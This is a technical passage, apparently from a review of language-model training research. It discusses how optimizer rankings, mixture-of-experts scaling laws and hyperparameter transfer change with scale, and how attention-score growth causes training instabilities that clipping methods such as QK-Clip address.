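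Liu and colleagues used a different rule, which multiplies Muon's update by 0.2√max(d_in, d_out) and applies AdamW's learning rate. In a square layer of width n, the entries of UVᵀ have a typical size of 1/√n, and the multiplier raises this to 0.2, close to the size they observed for AdamW's updates. But updates with entries of the same size can have very different effects, because Adam's update concentrates on a few directions and Muon's covers them all. The table shows how, under each rule, making the layer 16 times as wide changes the maximum factor by which one Muon update can stretch an input.

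| Rule for Muon's learning rate | Change at 16 times the width |
|---|---|
| μP for Muon | none |
| Adam's 1/n rule | 16 times smaller |
| Matched update size, AdamW's rate held constant | 4 times larger |
| Matched update size, AdamW's rate ∝ 1/n | 4 times smaller |

Qiu and colleagues tested all four rules on transformers of different widths, and the best learning rate transferred only under μP for Muon. Moonshot's rule may have worked in Moonshot's own experiments because the widths ranged only from 1,536 to 2,560. Over that range the multiplier rises by 29% and AdamW's learning rate falls by 13%, so Muon's effective step grows by 13%. Liu and colleagues also changed depth, batch size and training length along with width, and μP for width alone may not give the best learning rate when those change too.

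Switching from AdamW to Muon also changes how weight decay should scale with width. AdamW's learning rate η falls as 1/width, so the decay at each update, ηλ, falls at the same rate when the weight decay setting λ stays constant. Muon's learning rate doesn't fall, so the developer has to lower λ in wider models. When Qiu and colleagues scaled only the learning rate or only the weight decay correctly, Muon's gain shrank as models grew. When they scaled both as 1/width, which works well for AdamW, Muon's gain at 1.4 billion parameters dropped below 1.1, about what Wen and colleagues had found for a model of the same shape.

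Wen and colleagues did not use that rule, but they may have had a milder version of the same problem. They concluded that only Muon's learning rate needed retuning with scale and kept its weight decay fixed, whereas they adjusted AdamW's learning rate, weight decay, warmup and batch size. A full search at 1.2 billion parameters showed that the formula's settings for AdamW came within 0.003 of the best loss, but they report no such search for Muon. However, in their tests a single weight decay value had worked almost equally well up to 520 million parameters, and the 1.2-billion-parameter model is only 1.5 times as wide. A poor weight decay could explain part of the decline, but probably not all of it.

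A later result also suggests that controlling the size of the weights matters. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (Everett and Qiu, 2026) cites a follow-up by Wen's group in which ordinary Muon had a gain of about 1.1, while a version that holds the overall size of each weight matrix constant had a gain of 1.2 to 1.3.

Moonshot's 1.9-fold gain is harder to explain. Moonshot used batches 6 to 16 times larger than Qiu and colleagues did, which should favour Muon. Its AdamW baseline may also have been weaker than it looked. The baseline's learning rate was about 0.0009 at 545 million parameters, whereas Wen and colleagues generally found that rates between 0.004 and 0.008 worked best for their 520-million-parameter models. Moonshot's model was wider and shallower and used a different recipe, so the rates are not directly comparable, but the difference is large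 enough to raise doubts about a twofold gain.

### A lead during training can disappear

As with architectures, comparing optimizers before training ends can give the wrong winner. While the learning rate is high, the reducible loss includes both error that the optimizer has not yet corrected and noise from steps that overshoot. Lowering the learning rate removes most of the noise. Suppose optimizer A has 0.10 of uncorrected error and 0.03 of noise, while optimizer B has 0.08 and 0.06. During training, A has the lower reducible loss, 0.13 compared with 0.14. If the noise then disappears and nothing else changes, B finishes with the lower loss, 0.08 compared with 0.10.

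Wen and colleagues saw the loss curves of different optimizers cross several times during learning-rate decay, and recommend comparing only final checkpoints. They also found that a poor weight decay setting can lower the loss faster at first but then leave it on a plateau. Liu and colleagues saw a clear example of this when they trained an 800-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, about five times the usual amount. Muon without weight decay made faster progress early on, so it would have looked better in a shorter experiment. But some of its weights grew too large, and Muon with weight decay finished with a lower loss than both it and AdamW.

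Moonshot's largest comparison of the two optimizers used a pair of mixture-of-experts models with 2.24 billion active parameters. Liu and colleagues compared them 1.2 trillion tokens into a 5.7-trillion-token schedule, before the learning rate had fallen to its minimum. The Muon model scored higher on the coding benchmark HumanEval (37.2 against 29.3) but lower on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks (43.2 against 45.3). These scores are evidence that Muon works at this size, but they don't show how the models would have compared after a full schedule.

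### The best optimizer depends on batch size

The ranking of optimizers can change with batch size, even when every run is complete and well tuned. In *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026) trained language models on 1.7 billion tokens with Adam, Lion, Muon, SOAP and Shampoo, and retuned every optimizer at every batch size. SOAP had the lowest loss with batches of 128,000 to 1 million tokens, by up to 0.012. At 2 million tokens it came third, 0.021 behind Shampoo. At a loss of about 3, closing that gap would take roughly 15% more compute if loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is compute. Muon and Shampoo also swapped places between 512,000 and 2 million tokens, but the gap was less than 0.004 at both sizes, which could be noise.

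With 2 million tokens per batch, these runs made only about 800 updates. In a much longer run, the rankings might change at a different batch size, or they might not change at all.

Dang and colleagues trace the effect to gradient noise. A small batch gives a noisy estimate of the gradient, and an optimizer that amplifies weak directions also amplifies their noise. In a simple quadratic model, they compare ordinary gradient descent with Newton's method, which rescales each direction by its curvature. Newton's method removes the initial error faster but picks up more noise. They prove that gradient descent can do better with small batches and Newton's method with large ones, even when both use their best learning rate and momentum.

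A disagreement between two benchmarks fits this account. Semenov and colleagues found that MARS and AdEMAMix, two variants of Adam that average out gradient noise, outperformed Muon, whereas Wen and colleagues found that Muon outperformed MARS. Semenov and colleagues' most carefully tuned runs used batches of only 20,000 to 100,000 tokens, and Wen and colleagues think this explains most of the difference.

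A developer who uses a larger batch for the target run also needs to know how to adjust Muon's settings, but there is no reliable rule. One theoretical rule multiplies the learning rate by the same factor as the batch size, and another multiplies it by the square root of that factor. Dang and colleagues tested 216 combinations of rules on language models. At batches of 1 million tokens or more, both theoretical rules did worse than leaving the settings unchanged. The best combination kept the learning rate fixed and increased the weight decay in proportion to the batch size. For image classification, however, the square-root rule for the learning rate worked best.

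They suggest that no single rule works because different directions need different adjustments. To test this, they took a partly trained Muon model and raised the batch size 16-fold, using the square-root rule. The loss was higher than in a run that kept the small batches. They then kept the small-batch updates in the 768 most sharply curved directions, out of about 85 million. This removed 35% to 59.5% of the loss gap over the next 8% of training, while doing the same in 768 random directions changed the gap by at most 3%.

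### The best optimizer depends on training length

Developers often train a smaller model on far more tokens than would make the best use of training compute, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Everett and Qiu studied how this affects optimizers, using models of 51 to 253 million parameters. They started at 20 tokens per parameter and increased this up to 256-fold for the smallest model, tuning the learning rate each time.

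Muon kept a roughly constant advantage over AdamW across most of this range, and SOAP overtook Muon in the longest runs of the two smaller models. Wen and colleagues had also seen SOAP overtake Muon, at 8 to 16 times the standard training length. The largest change came from ADANA, a variant of Adam that averages gradients over increasingly long periods as training proceeds. At 20 tokens per parameter, ADANA was well behind Muon and SOAP, and a developer who tested only at that length would have rejected it. In the longest runs, it passed Muon and became competitive with SOAP.

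The best settings also changed with training length. Lowering the learning rate linearly worked best at the standard length, but cosine decay was better at 8 and 32 times that length. The best weight decay grew roughly with the square root of training length. On the smallest model, as training became 128 times longer, the best averaging period for AdamW's squared gradients rose from 20 updates to 1,280, and Muon's best momentum period rose from 20 to 640. An optimizer can therefore appear to lose its advantage if its settings stay fixed across training lengths.

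Changing the optimizer can also shift the best ratio of data to model size. Qiu and colleagues estimated that the best ratio on their data was 9.6 tokens per parameter for AdamW and 7.4 for Muon. When an optimizer gets more out of each token, additional tokens help less, so some of the compute is better used on a larger model.

### Muon and SOAP in larger runs

Wen and colleagues fitted separate scaling laws to AdamW and Muon and predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter. Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026) show why such forecasts are fragile in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*. They trained models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters with five optimizers, at 30 to 200 tokens per parameter, and fitted the usual two-variable law to each optimizer. The irreducible loss should depend only on the data, but the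 fitted values were 2.11 for AdamW, 1.90 for Muon and 1.80 for Scion, a relative of Muon. The estimate of AdamW's coefficient A was 4,966, with a standard deviation of 4,612 when they left out one run at a time. As in other scaling-law fits, a change in one constant can be offset by changes in the others, so the fitted exponents reveal little about which optimizer will scale better.

Their solution is to fit all five constants to AdamW and give every other optimizer just two of its own:

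L = A/(ρ_N N)^α + B/(ρ_D D)^β + E.

Here ρ_N and ρ_D measure how much larger a model and how much more data AdamW would need to match the other optimizer. Using these factors makes the estimates much more stable and reduces extrapolation errors, but it also assumes the gain is the same at every scale. Under that assumption, a model with N parameters trained on D tokens with the other optimizer always matches an AdamW model with ρ_N N parameters trained on ρ_D D tokens, which takes ρ_N × ρ_D times the compute. The law can therefore measure a constant gain, but it can't show whether the gain shrinks as runs get larger.

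Larger training runs give more direct evidence. Khona and colleagues at NVIDIA trained an 8-billion-parameter dense model and mixture-of-experts models with 30 and 72 billion total parameters, on up to 3 trillion tokens. Muon and SOAP consistently beat AdamW, and an improved version of SOAP was slightly ahead of Muon. In the 30-billion-parameter model, Muon had a lower loss than AdamW at the same batch size of 25 million tokens. The gap mattered most with larger batches, where AdamW got worse while Muon and SOAP remained stable at batch sizes up to 100 million tokens.

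The benchmark results were less uniform. At 72 billion parameters, the model trained using Muon with twice AdamW's batch size averaged higher than the AdamW model on coding (63.5 against 59.0) but lower on mathematics (80.8 against 84.0).

These results make it unlikely that Muon's advantage generally disappears above a billion parameters, but they don't refute Wen and colleagues' forecast, which was for much shorter training with far smaller batches. They also don't show precisely how large the gain is, because NVIDIA's researchers matched update sizes, as Moonshot had, instead of tuning each optimizer separately, and did not convert the differences in loss into compute.

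Details that are harmless in small models can also make a good optimizer fail in a large one. To save time, the standard version of SOAP recomputes its rotation only about every ten updates, and it leaves the latest gradient out of the calculation. With large batches, this made training oscillate. The oscillations died out in a model with 621 million parameters, but a model with 8 billion diverged and ended up much worse than AdamW. Recomputing the rotation at every update, with the latest gradient included, solved the problem.

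Muon's polynomial may pose a similar risk. Liu and colleagues found that ten rounds were more accurate than five but did not improve performance, so they kept five. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* tracks the singular values in models of 77 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Its extrapolation implies that settings that work in small runs can fail in some late layers of frontier models. DeepSeek-V4's developers use a more accurate sequence of ten polynomials.

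### What a proxy run has to match

A ranking of optimizers from small runs is credible only if each optimizer's settings were tuned separately and scaled by their own rule. Qiu and colleagues checked their scaling rules by halving and doubling the learning rate and the weight decay in the larger models. None of these changes lowered the loss by more than 0.1%, about the variation they saw between identical runs. If such a change lowers the loss noticeably, the measured gain at that size reflects poor settings as well as the optimizer.

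Every run also needs to finish its learning-rate decay and use a ratio of tokens to parameters close to the target's. The proxy should contain the same kinds of layers as the target and use the same implementation of the optimizer. Khona and colleagues found that Muon worked worse than AdamW on the small convolution filters in the state-space blocks of their hybrid models, which they would have missed with proxies built only from standard transformer blocks.

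Batch size is the hardest condition to match. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens would make only 800 updates with NVIDIA's batches of 25 million tokens, so a small proxy run can't have both the target's batch size and a realistic number of updates. The developer can instead rank the optimizers at several batch sizes and training lengths. A ranking that stays the same is more likely to hold for the target. If the ranking changes as the batch size or training length gets closer to the target's, the developer needs a larger test.

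The comparison also has to cover several model sizes, because a gain of 1.4 measured at one size could hold steady or shrink as models grow. If loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), a decline in the gain from 1.4 to 1.1 changes the loss by about 1.2%, which is fairly easy to detect when the variation between runs is 0.1%. To find out whether the optimizer or its settings caused the decline, the developer has to repeat the halving and doubling test at each size.

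## Moving from dense to mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model runs only a few of its experts for each token, so a developer can add experts, and therefore parameters, while compute per token stays almost the same. This leaves no correct value for N, the number of parameters, in a scaling law fitted to dense proxy runs. Researchers have fitted new laws to MoE models. An influential early one predicted that their advantage over dense models would disappear at very large sizes, but later work found the opposite. Developers also need new rules for choosing training settings, mainly because each expert processes only a small part of every batch.

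### How a router picks experts

Each transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a *feed-forward* part, which processes every token separately and holds most of the parameters. An MoE model replaces the feed-forward part, in every layer or every second one, with many parallel networks, the experts. A small matrix called the *router* turns a token's vector x into one score per expert. The layer runs only the k experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs:

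h(x) = g₁(x)f₁(x) + … + g_k(x)f_k(x),

where each f is the output of a chosen expert and each g is a weight computed from its score.

Routers are hard to train because the choice of experts is all-or-nothing. *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (Clark, de las Casas and colleagues, 2022) explains that the gradient adjusts the weights g of the experts that ran but doesn't directly improve the selection. A router may also send most tokens to a few experts, so developers add a balancing mechanism, such as a penalty for uneven use. When an expert received more than twice its even share of tokens, Clark and colleagues' software also dropped tokens at random, and those tokens skipped the layer.

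Parameter counts in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024) show how much larger a model's total size can be than its active size, the number of parameters used for each token. In a layer of width d, attention has 4d² parameters and an ordinary feed-forward part has 8d². With 64 experts of that size and one active per token, the layer has 516d² parameters but uses only 12d² for each token, a ratio of 43. Using the active count in a dense scaling law ignores the other 63 experts, while using the total assumes that every token uses every parameter.

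A mixture-of-experts model performs like a dense model whose size is between its active and total parameter counts, and that size depends on the text. Clark and colleagues estimated that a model with 110 million active parameters and 32 experts matched a dense model of 370 million parameters on their validation data. On two other text collections, their estimates of the equivalent dense size were 284 million and 535 million.

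Besides the number of experts, mixture-of-experts (MoE) models add other new variables. The *activation ratio* A is the share of experts that run for each token, so a lower ratio means a sparser model. *Granularity* G is the size of an ordinary feed-forward layer divided by the size of one expert. Starting from 64 full-size experts with one active, a granularity of 8 gives 512 experts, each an eighth as large, with eight active. Total and active parameters stay the same, but the router can combine experts in many more ways. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compares five earlier MoE laws against a list of five variables that includes total size, active size and amount of data, and none of those laws covers more than three.

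### Why the benefit of routing seemed to fade

Clark and colleagues trained 168 models, with six base sizes, up to 512 experts and three methods of routing. They called the number of active parameters N and the number of experts E. Apart from a correction for very small and very large E, their law is

log L = a log N + b log E + c log N log E + d.

The benefit of adding experts depends on b + c log N, where N is the number of active parameters. For the best routing method, b was −0.108 and c was 0.009. Ignoring the correction, ten times as many experts lower the loss by about 8% at N = 100 million and 6% at N = 1 billion. The benefit reaches zero when log N = 0.108/0.009 = 12, which is at N = 1 trillion. Clark and colleagues put this cutoff at 937 billion using unrounded constants. For the other two routing methods, it was about 85 billion.

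The cutoff is very sensitive to c. The cutoff would be about 5 trillion if c were 0.0085 and about 230 billion if c were 0.0095. The larger problem was that every model trained on 130 billion tokens, which is 100 tokens per active parameter at 1.3 billion parameters but only 0.14 at 937 billion.

With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, the two-variable law for dense models predicts that a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 130 billion tokens, has a loss penalty of 0.32 for its limited size and 0.18 for its limited data. At 937 billion parameters and the same number of tokens, the size penalty falls to 0.03 while the data penalty stays at 0.18. If extra experts mainly act like extra parameters, adding them at that size can barely lower the loss. Clark and colleagues warned that their values held only for 130 billion tokens, and they expected the cutoff to rise with more tokens.

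Krajewski and colleagues let the training length vary, along with the size of the experts. They ran more than 100 experiments on MoE models with 129 million to 3.7 billion total parameters, 16 to 130 billion tokens and granularities from 1 to 16, all with 64 times as many feed-forward parameters as a dense model of the same active size. They fitted

L = c + (g/G^γ + a)/N^α + b/D^β,

where N is now the total number of parameters. Smaller experts reduce the size penalty but leave the data penalty unchanged. When each design used its best combination of size, data and granularity, the advantage of MoE models grew with compute. At 10²⁰ FLOPs, a dense model needed 20 times the compute to match an MoE model, and the fitted curves put the factor above 40 beyond 10²⁵.

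The best granularity also rose with compute, from 8 at 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs to 64 at 6 × 10²⁴. But using very small experts takes more computation for routing, because the router has to score more of them. In one small model, training was fastest in real time at a granularity of 8, and at 16 the extra routing time outweighed the gain.

Krajewski and colleagues explain the earlier result by arguing that MoE models need longer training than dense ones, so dense models eventually win as models grow if the number of tokens is fixed. But with their own constants, the predicted loss for 1 trillion active parameters and 130 billion tokens is lower for an MoE model with full-size experts (1.73) than for a dense model (2.01). The fixed number of tokens can explain why the benefit of MoE faded in Clark and colleagues' runs, but their prediction that dense models would overtake MoE models probably results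 as much from extending their formula far beyond the models they trained.

The 40-fold figure is an extrapolation too. Krajewski and colleagues estimate an irreducible loss of only 0.47. Their law predicts a total loss of 1.37 at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, which is below other researchers' estimates of the irreducible loss alone (1.68 to 2.01). Different text and tokenizers account for some of the difference, but the estimated gain this far beyond the data depends heavily on the irreducible loss. The finding that the advantage grows is better supported, since a later study with more and larger models reached the same conclusion.

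### Predicting an MoE model's advantage and then training it

That study, *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025), came from Ant Group, the developer of the Ling models. The team trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters and fitted a law for the compute-equivalent gain of an MoE model over a dense one. The gain rises as the activation ratio falls and as compute increases. They put the best range for granularity at 8 to 12, which would be 16 to 24 under Krajewski and colleagues' definition.

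They searched for the best learning rate and batch size for MoE and dense models separately, which makes an undertuned baseline less likely. They also found that the best split of compute between model size and training tokens differs for the two. According to their fits, the best MoE model at 10²² FLOPs uses 44% less compute per token than the best dense model and trains on 1.8 times as many tokens. A developer who chose an MoE model's size from a ladder of dense models would therefore make it too large and train it on too few tokens.

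For a model with an activation ratio of 3.1% and a granularity of 12, the law predicted a gain of more than 7 at 10²² FLOPs. To test this, Tian and colleagues trained an MoE model with 17.5 billion total and 0.85 billion active parameters, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters, on the same trillion tokens. The dense model used about 7.2 times as much compute, but the MoE model finished with a slightly lower loss and slightly better benchmark results.

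The test confirms that the gain was at least about 7 for this pair, but a true gain of 10 would have produced the same outcome. Both models also trained on far more tokens than is compute-optimal, about 160 per parameter for the dense model and nearly 1,200 per active parameter for the MoE model. The gain is also measured in FLOPs rather than time. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* describe an MoE model that outperformed a dense one of similar size even though it used the hardware less efficiently, and that inefficiency reduces the time saved.

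Marin also made a public forecast for a much larger MoE model. *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the model has 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active, and that the team registered a predicted loss of 2.252 before training started. The final loss was lower. The run used 10²³ FLOPs, enough to train a model with 16 billion active parameters on about 1 trillion tokens. The largest Delphi run used the same amount of compute, and its loss came within 0.2% of its forecast.

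A loss below the forecast is good for the model but is still a forecast error. A developer deciding whether to pay for a run may care only that the loss is no higher than forecast, but when comparing designs, errors in either direction are equally harmful. If a run finished 1% below the forecast of 2.252, the forecast would have understated the value of its compute by a factor of about 1.2 if loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), and about 1.35 with Besiroglu and colleagues' constants. Counting every loss below the forecast as a success would also reward forecasts that are too high, so the size of the error, regardless of its sign, is the fairer measure.

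The right response to such an error depends on its cause. The fitted irreducible loss may have been too high, the settings may have suited the large model better than the small ones, or the recipe may have improved after the fit. The developer should change only the curve in the first case, but not in the other two.

### Scaling rules for experts and routers

Suppose a batch has 4 million tokens and 8 of 256 experts are active for each token. If the router spreads tokens evenly, each expert processes 125,000 of them per update, while the attention weights and the router learn from all 4 million, so the experts' gradients are noisier. Adding experts therefore changes both the architecture and the experts' batch size. μP covers changes of shape, and batch-size rules assume a fixed model, so neither accounts for both changes together.

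*μ-Parameterization for Mixture of Experts* (Małaśnicki, Ciebiera et al., 2025) extends μP to MoE models trained with Adam. Both dimensions of an expert's matrices grow with the model's width, so experts follow μP's rules for hidden layers. The router follows the rules for the output layer because, like that layer, it maps a vector whose length grows with the model's width to a fixed number of scores.

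With these rules, the best learning rate stayed nearly the same across widths, rising only slightly. It also transferred when the researchers scaled the experts but not the router, so the experiments give little evidence that the router's rule matters. Adding experts lowered the best rate slightly. The best rate did not transfer when the granularity changed. The researchers derived the rules assuming a fixed number of active experts and a fixed ratio of expert size to model width, and changing the granularity alters both.

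Jiang, Bordelon and colleagues added rules for these dimensions in *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Experts Layers* (2026). They divide the combined output by the number of active experts. If each expert becomes m times as large relative to the model's width, they also divide the learning rate and initial weights of each expert's second matrix by m. For depth, they use the CompleteP rule. In models with 51 million to 2 billion total parameters, the best learning rate and initialization then transferred across width, depth, number of experts and expert size.

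This held only at a fixed activation ratio, which was 1/4 in one set of experiments and 1/12 in another. Jiang and colleagues' theory describes the limit of infinitely many experts, where the training dynamics depend on the activation ratio but not on the number of experts. They don't expect settings to transfer between ratios, because each expert's share of the batch changes, and a direct test partly confirmed this.

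Each run in their main experiments covered only about 1 billion tokens, used half its updates for warmup and never lowered the learning rate. They also had to adjust several constants on the small model first, including the router learning rate, which they set to one-sixteenth of the default. Without these adjustments, training became unstable near the best learning rate and the load on the experts stayed uneven.

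### How much does sparsity change the best settings?

Developers would like to change the activation ratio between proxy and target, because very sparse models use hardware inefficiently at small sizes. Peng, Dibua and colleagues (2026) argue in *Complete-muE* that developers can even tune a dense model and transfer its settings to any MoE model. Their method first splits the dense feed-forward part into experts that are all active. μP can handle this step by treating the combined size of the active experts as the width. The method then reduces the number of active experts.

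In the second step, each expert's batch and its total number of training tokens shrink by the same factor. Mlodozeniec and colleagues' rules multiply the learning rate by the square root of the batch ratio divided by the token ratio, so these two changes together leave the learning rate unchanged. The experts' gradients are still noisier, and Peng and colleagues expect this to move the best settings a little. In tests on language and image models, they found that the best settings drifted only slightly.

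The largest measurement of the effect comes from Ant Group again. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity*, made 1,800 training runs with the Muon optimizer, on models with up to 6 billion total parameters and activation ratios from 1 (dense) to 1/32. They did not use μP but fitted the best settings directly:

best learning rate = 0.834 × C^(−0.139) × A^(0.136)

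best batch size = 6.48 × D^(0.518) × A^(−0.084)

When a dense model is replaced by one with 1/64 of its experts active, and compute and data stay the same, the best learning rate falls by 43% and the best batch size rises by 42%. Even with the larger batch, each expert processes only about 1/45 as many tokens per update as a dense layer would. Tian and colleagues attribute the lower learning rate to the noise that remains with so few tokens per expert.

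These exponents are small enough to explain why earlier studies disagreed. The 2025 study from the same group concluded that one law was adequate for activation ratios from 4.7% to 10.9%. Over that range, the best learning rate under the new formula changes by only 12%, which a search that doubles the rate at each step would miss. The formula is also consistent with the slight fall in the best learning rate that Małaśnicki and colleagues found as they added experts. They kept the number of active experts fixed, so adding experts also made their models sparser.

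Two smaller experiments gave mixed support for the formula's structure. Doubling the number of experts and halving their size, with the activation ratio fixed, left the best settings nearly unchanged. Doubling only the number of active experts lowered the best batch size, as the formula predicts, but also lowered the best learning rate. Tian and colleagues say both shifts agree with the formula, but it doesn't predict the lower learning rate, because its sparsity term raises the rate by 10% and the extra compute could at most cancel that increase.

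### Changing width, sparsity and training length together

In their stepwise method, Kim and colleagues used μP across width and a fitted law across training length. They also made the models sparser as they widened them, increasing the number of experts in proportion to width while keeping the number of active experts fixed. In the first test, width grew from 256 to 2,048, the number of experts from 16 to 128, and total parameters from 0.6 to 30.7 billion. The best learning rate was the same at all four sizes.

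This appears to contradict Jiang and colleagues' warning about sparsity, but the test may have been too coarse to detect a change. Under Tian and colleagues' 2026 formula, an eightfold fall in the activation ratio lowers the best learning rate by about 25%, whereas most neighbouring rates in Kim and colleagues' search differed by a factor of 2 or 3. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of sparsity and width. They also combined Muon's matched update size with a learning rate proportional to 1/n, a rule under which Qiu and colleagues found no transfer in dense models. Over an eightfold change in width, that rule differs from μP for Muon by a factor of about 2.8, roughly one step in the search.

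The best learning rate fell as training length increased. At about 500 billion tokens, the best rate for the proxy was 0.00090, and extending the fitted line to the target's 10 trillion tokens gave 0.000385. To check the method, Kim and colleagues refitted the line using only results from 255 to 350 billion tokens and predicted the best rates near 500 billion. The predictions were 3% to 6% too high.

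That check extended the line to only 1.4 times as many tokens, while the real forecast extended it to 20 times as many. The refitted line was also flatter, and at 10 trillion tokens it gives a learning rate of about 0.00051, a third higher than the one the team used. The loss may be nearly the same at both rates, but the predicted rate is less certain than the small errors suggest.

| Study | Best learning rate nearly constant across | Best learning rate changed with |
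|---|---|---|
| Małaśnicki and colleagues | Width; number of experts, with a slight fall | Granularity |
| Jiang and colleagues | Width, depth, number and size of experts, at a fixed activation ratio | Activation ratio |
| Peng and colleagues | Number of active experts, total experts and expert size | Small drifts only |
| Kim and colleagues | Width and number of experts, increased together | Training length |
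| Tian and colleagues (2026) | Granularity at a fixed activation ratio | Compute and activation ratio |

Ignoring sparsity seems to do little harm if the developer fits the other terms on MoE models. Tian and colleagues tested this on a model with 12 billion total parameters and 1/64 of its experts active, which was sparser and trained with more compute than any in their fit. They compared their predicted settings with those from two older laws that have no term for the activation ratio. When they refitted the older laws to their own runs, the resulting settings raised the training loss by 0.10% and 0.14%, equivalent to 2% to 3% of compute if loss is proportional to C^(−0.05). With the constants originally published for other recipes, the loss rose several times as much, by 0.7% and 0.9%, or 15% to 20% of compute.

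## Training failures that appear only in large models

Developers fit scaling laws to runs that finished training, so a fitted curve can't be used to predict whether a larger run will break down. The loss may jump and then recover, which is called a *loss spike*, or training may *diverge*, meaning the loss keeps rising or the numbers overflow. A design change can cause either problem at a size larger than any in the ladder, as happened when Khona and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter SOAP run diverged.

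Researchers understand two causes fairly well: attention scores that keep growing, and signals that get stronger with each layer. Small runs can often reveal both, but usually only if the developer logs more than the loss.

### How attention scores grow out of control

Each attention layer contains several *heads*, which work in parallel. A head compares tokens by giving each one a query vector q and a key vector k. The score for a pair of tokens is

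z = q·k/√d,

where d is the length of the vectors. The head then gives each token a weight proportional to e^z, scaled so that the weights add up to 1, and outputs a weighted average of information from the tokens.

If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their attention weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. If all three scores become ten times larger, the first token's weight rises to 99.995%, and the other two contribute almost nothing to the head's output. A small change in the first score then affects its weight about 5,000 times less, so training receives almost no signal for correcting the choice.

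When scores are large, a small update can also switch a head's attention from one token to another. If two tokens both have a score of 1,000, raising one score by 0.5% adds 5 to it, which makes that token's weight about 150 times the other's.

Attention scores can grow quickly because queries and keys both come from trained weight matrices. If all the weights in both matrices double, the scores quadruple. Normalizing the layer's input doesn't prevent this, because the weights can still grow.

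### How layers amplify a signal

In an ordinary transformer, *residual connections* add each layer's output to the running signal and pass the old signal on at its original strength, at any depth. If a design instead multiplies the old signal by a factor g at every layer, L layers multiply it by g^L. With g = 1.05, the signal is 3.2 times as strong after 24 layers, 19 times after 60 and about 350 times after 120. The same factors multiply the gradients on the backward pass. Such a design can therefore seem harmless in a shallow proxy but fail in a deep target, and widening the proxy wouldn't reveal the problem.

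The two failures can occur separately. In *Certifying Residual Architectures from Their Primitives* (2026), researchers removed normalization from a 12-layer transformer. Its attention scores rose sharply after about 6,750 updates and every run diverged, although the signal passing between layers stayed about as large as in stable models. When the researchers normalized only the inputs to the queries and keys, all five repeat runs trained successfully.

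### Reproducing the failures in small models

By 2023, several teams had reported training failures in large models that had not appeared in smaller ones with the same settings. In one case, the attention scores in a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters grew too large. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, showed that small models fail in the same way at higher learning rates. They trained transformers similar to GPT-2 with AdamW, at learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. Larger models diverged at lower learning rates, so a high learning rate in a small model can stand in for an ordinary one in a large model.

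Query-key normalization, which had worked in the large vision model, also worked here. It rescales the queries and keys to a standard size before the attention head computes its scores, and it let a model with 1.2 billion parameters train at a learning rate of 0.3. μP kept the best learning rate stable across model sizes, but high rates still required the normalization. Successful learning-rate transfer therefore doesn't guarantee that a large run will be stable.

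Wortsman and colleagues also predicted a training failure. For each learning rate, they recorded the largest attention score in the first layer after 2,000 updates and fitted a quadratic curve to its growth with model size. Every run with a score above 10,000 had diverged. At a learning rate of 0.01, the curve passed 10,000 at the next model size, 4.8 billion parameters. They trained that model without query-key normalization, and it diverged. Its largest score was close to the prediction.

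The threshold of 10,000 came from runs that had already failed. To test whether they could have found it with a small model, the researchers forced the largest score in a 10-million-parameter model to a series of values. The loss began to worsen at about 1,000. At 10,000, it was higher than that of a model with no attention or feed-forward layers.

The researchers also reproduced a second known failure, this one in the output layer. The output layer's scores determine the probability of each possible next token. Only the differences between scores affect these probabilities, so the ordinary loss doesn't stop all the scores from drifting far below zero together. This drift happened late in training at every model size when the researchers used no weight decay. A small penalty on the drift, called *z-loss*, prevented it.

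Extrapolating the size of the gradients revealed a third problem. The gradients shrank as models and learning rates grew, until they were about as small as AdamW's epsilon, which is usually 10⁻⁸. Because AdamW adds epsilon to the number it divides by, updates are then about half their intended size. In a 4.8-billion-parameter model with a learning rate of 0.3, lowering epsilon to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss, while raising it to 10⁻⁶ made training diverge.

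These experiments examined slow divergence, not sudden loss spikes, and all the models were trained with AdamW. Switching to a different optimizer can make attention scores grow at learning rates that were safe with AdamW.

### Muon's attention scores in Kimi K2

When Moonshot scaled up Muon, it found that attention scores grew out of control more often than with AdamW. *Kimi K2* (2025), its technical report, describes a mid-sized test model with 53 billion total and 9 billion active parameters, in which the largest score quickly passed 1,000. The report says scores this large usually lead to loss spikes and sometimes to divergence, but it doesn't say whether this run failed.

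Moonshot could not use query-key normalization in Kimi K2 because the model uses *multi-head latent attention*, which saves memory by storing a compressed version of the keys. The finished model never fully reconstructs the keys, so it can't normalize them. Moonshot instead developed QK-Clip, which acts on the weights after each update. If a head's largest attention score S exceeds a limit τ, the basic form of QK-Clip multiplies the head's query and key weights by √(τ/S). With τ = 100 and S = 400, both sets of weights halve and the score falls to 100. Heads below the limit are unchanged.

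Moonshot then trained Kimi K2, which has 1.04 trillion total and 32 billion active parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. During the first 70,000 updates, attention scores in 12.7% of the heads reached the limit of 100 at least once. After that, the scores fell below the limit, so QK-Clip had no further effect.

Moonshot didn't train Kimi K2 without clipping, so the evidence that the full model needed it comes from the 53-billion-parameter test. Moonshot also tried a stricter limit of 30 on a model with 3 billion total parameters and found almost no effect on the loss. That experiment tested for side effects and doesn't show whether the scores would have grown in a model of that size without clipping.

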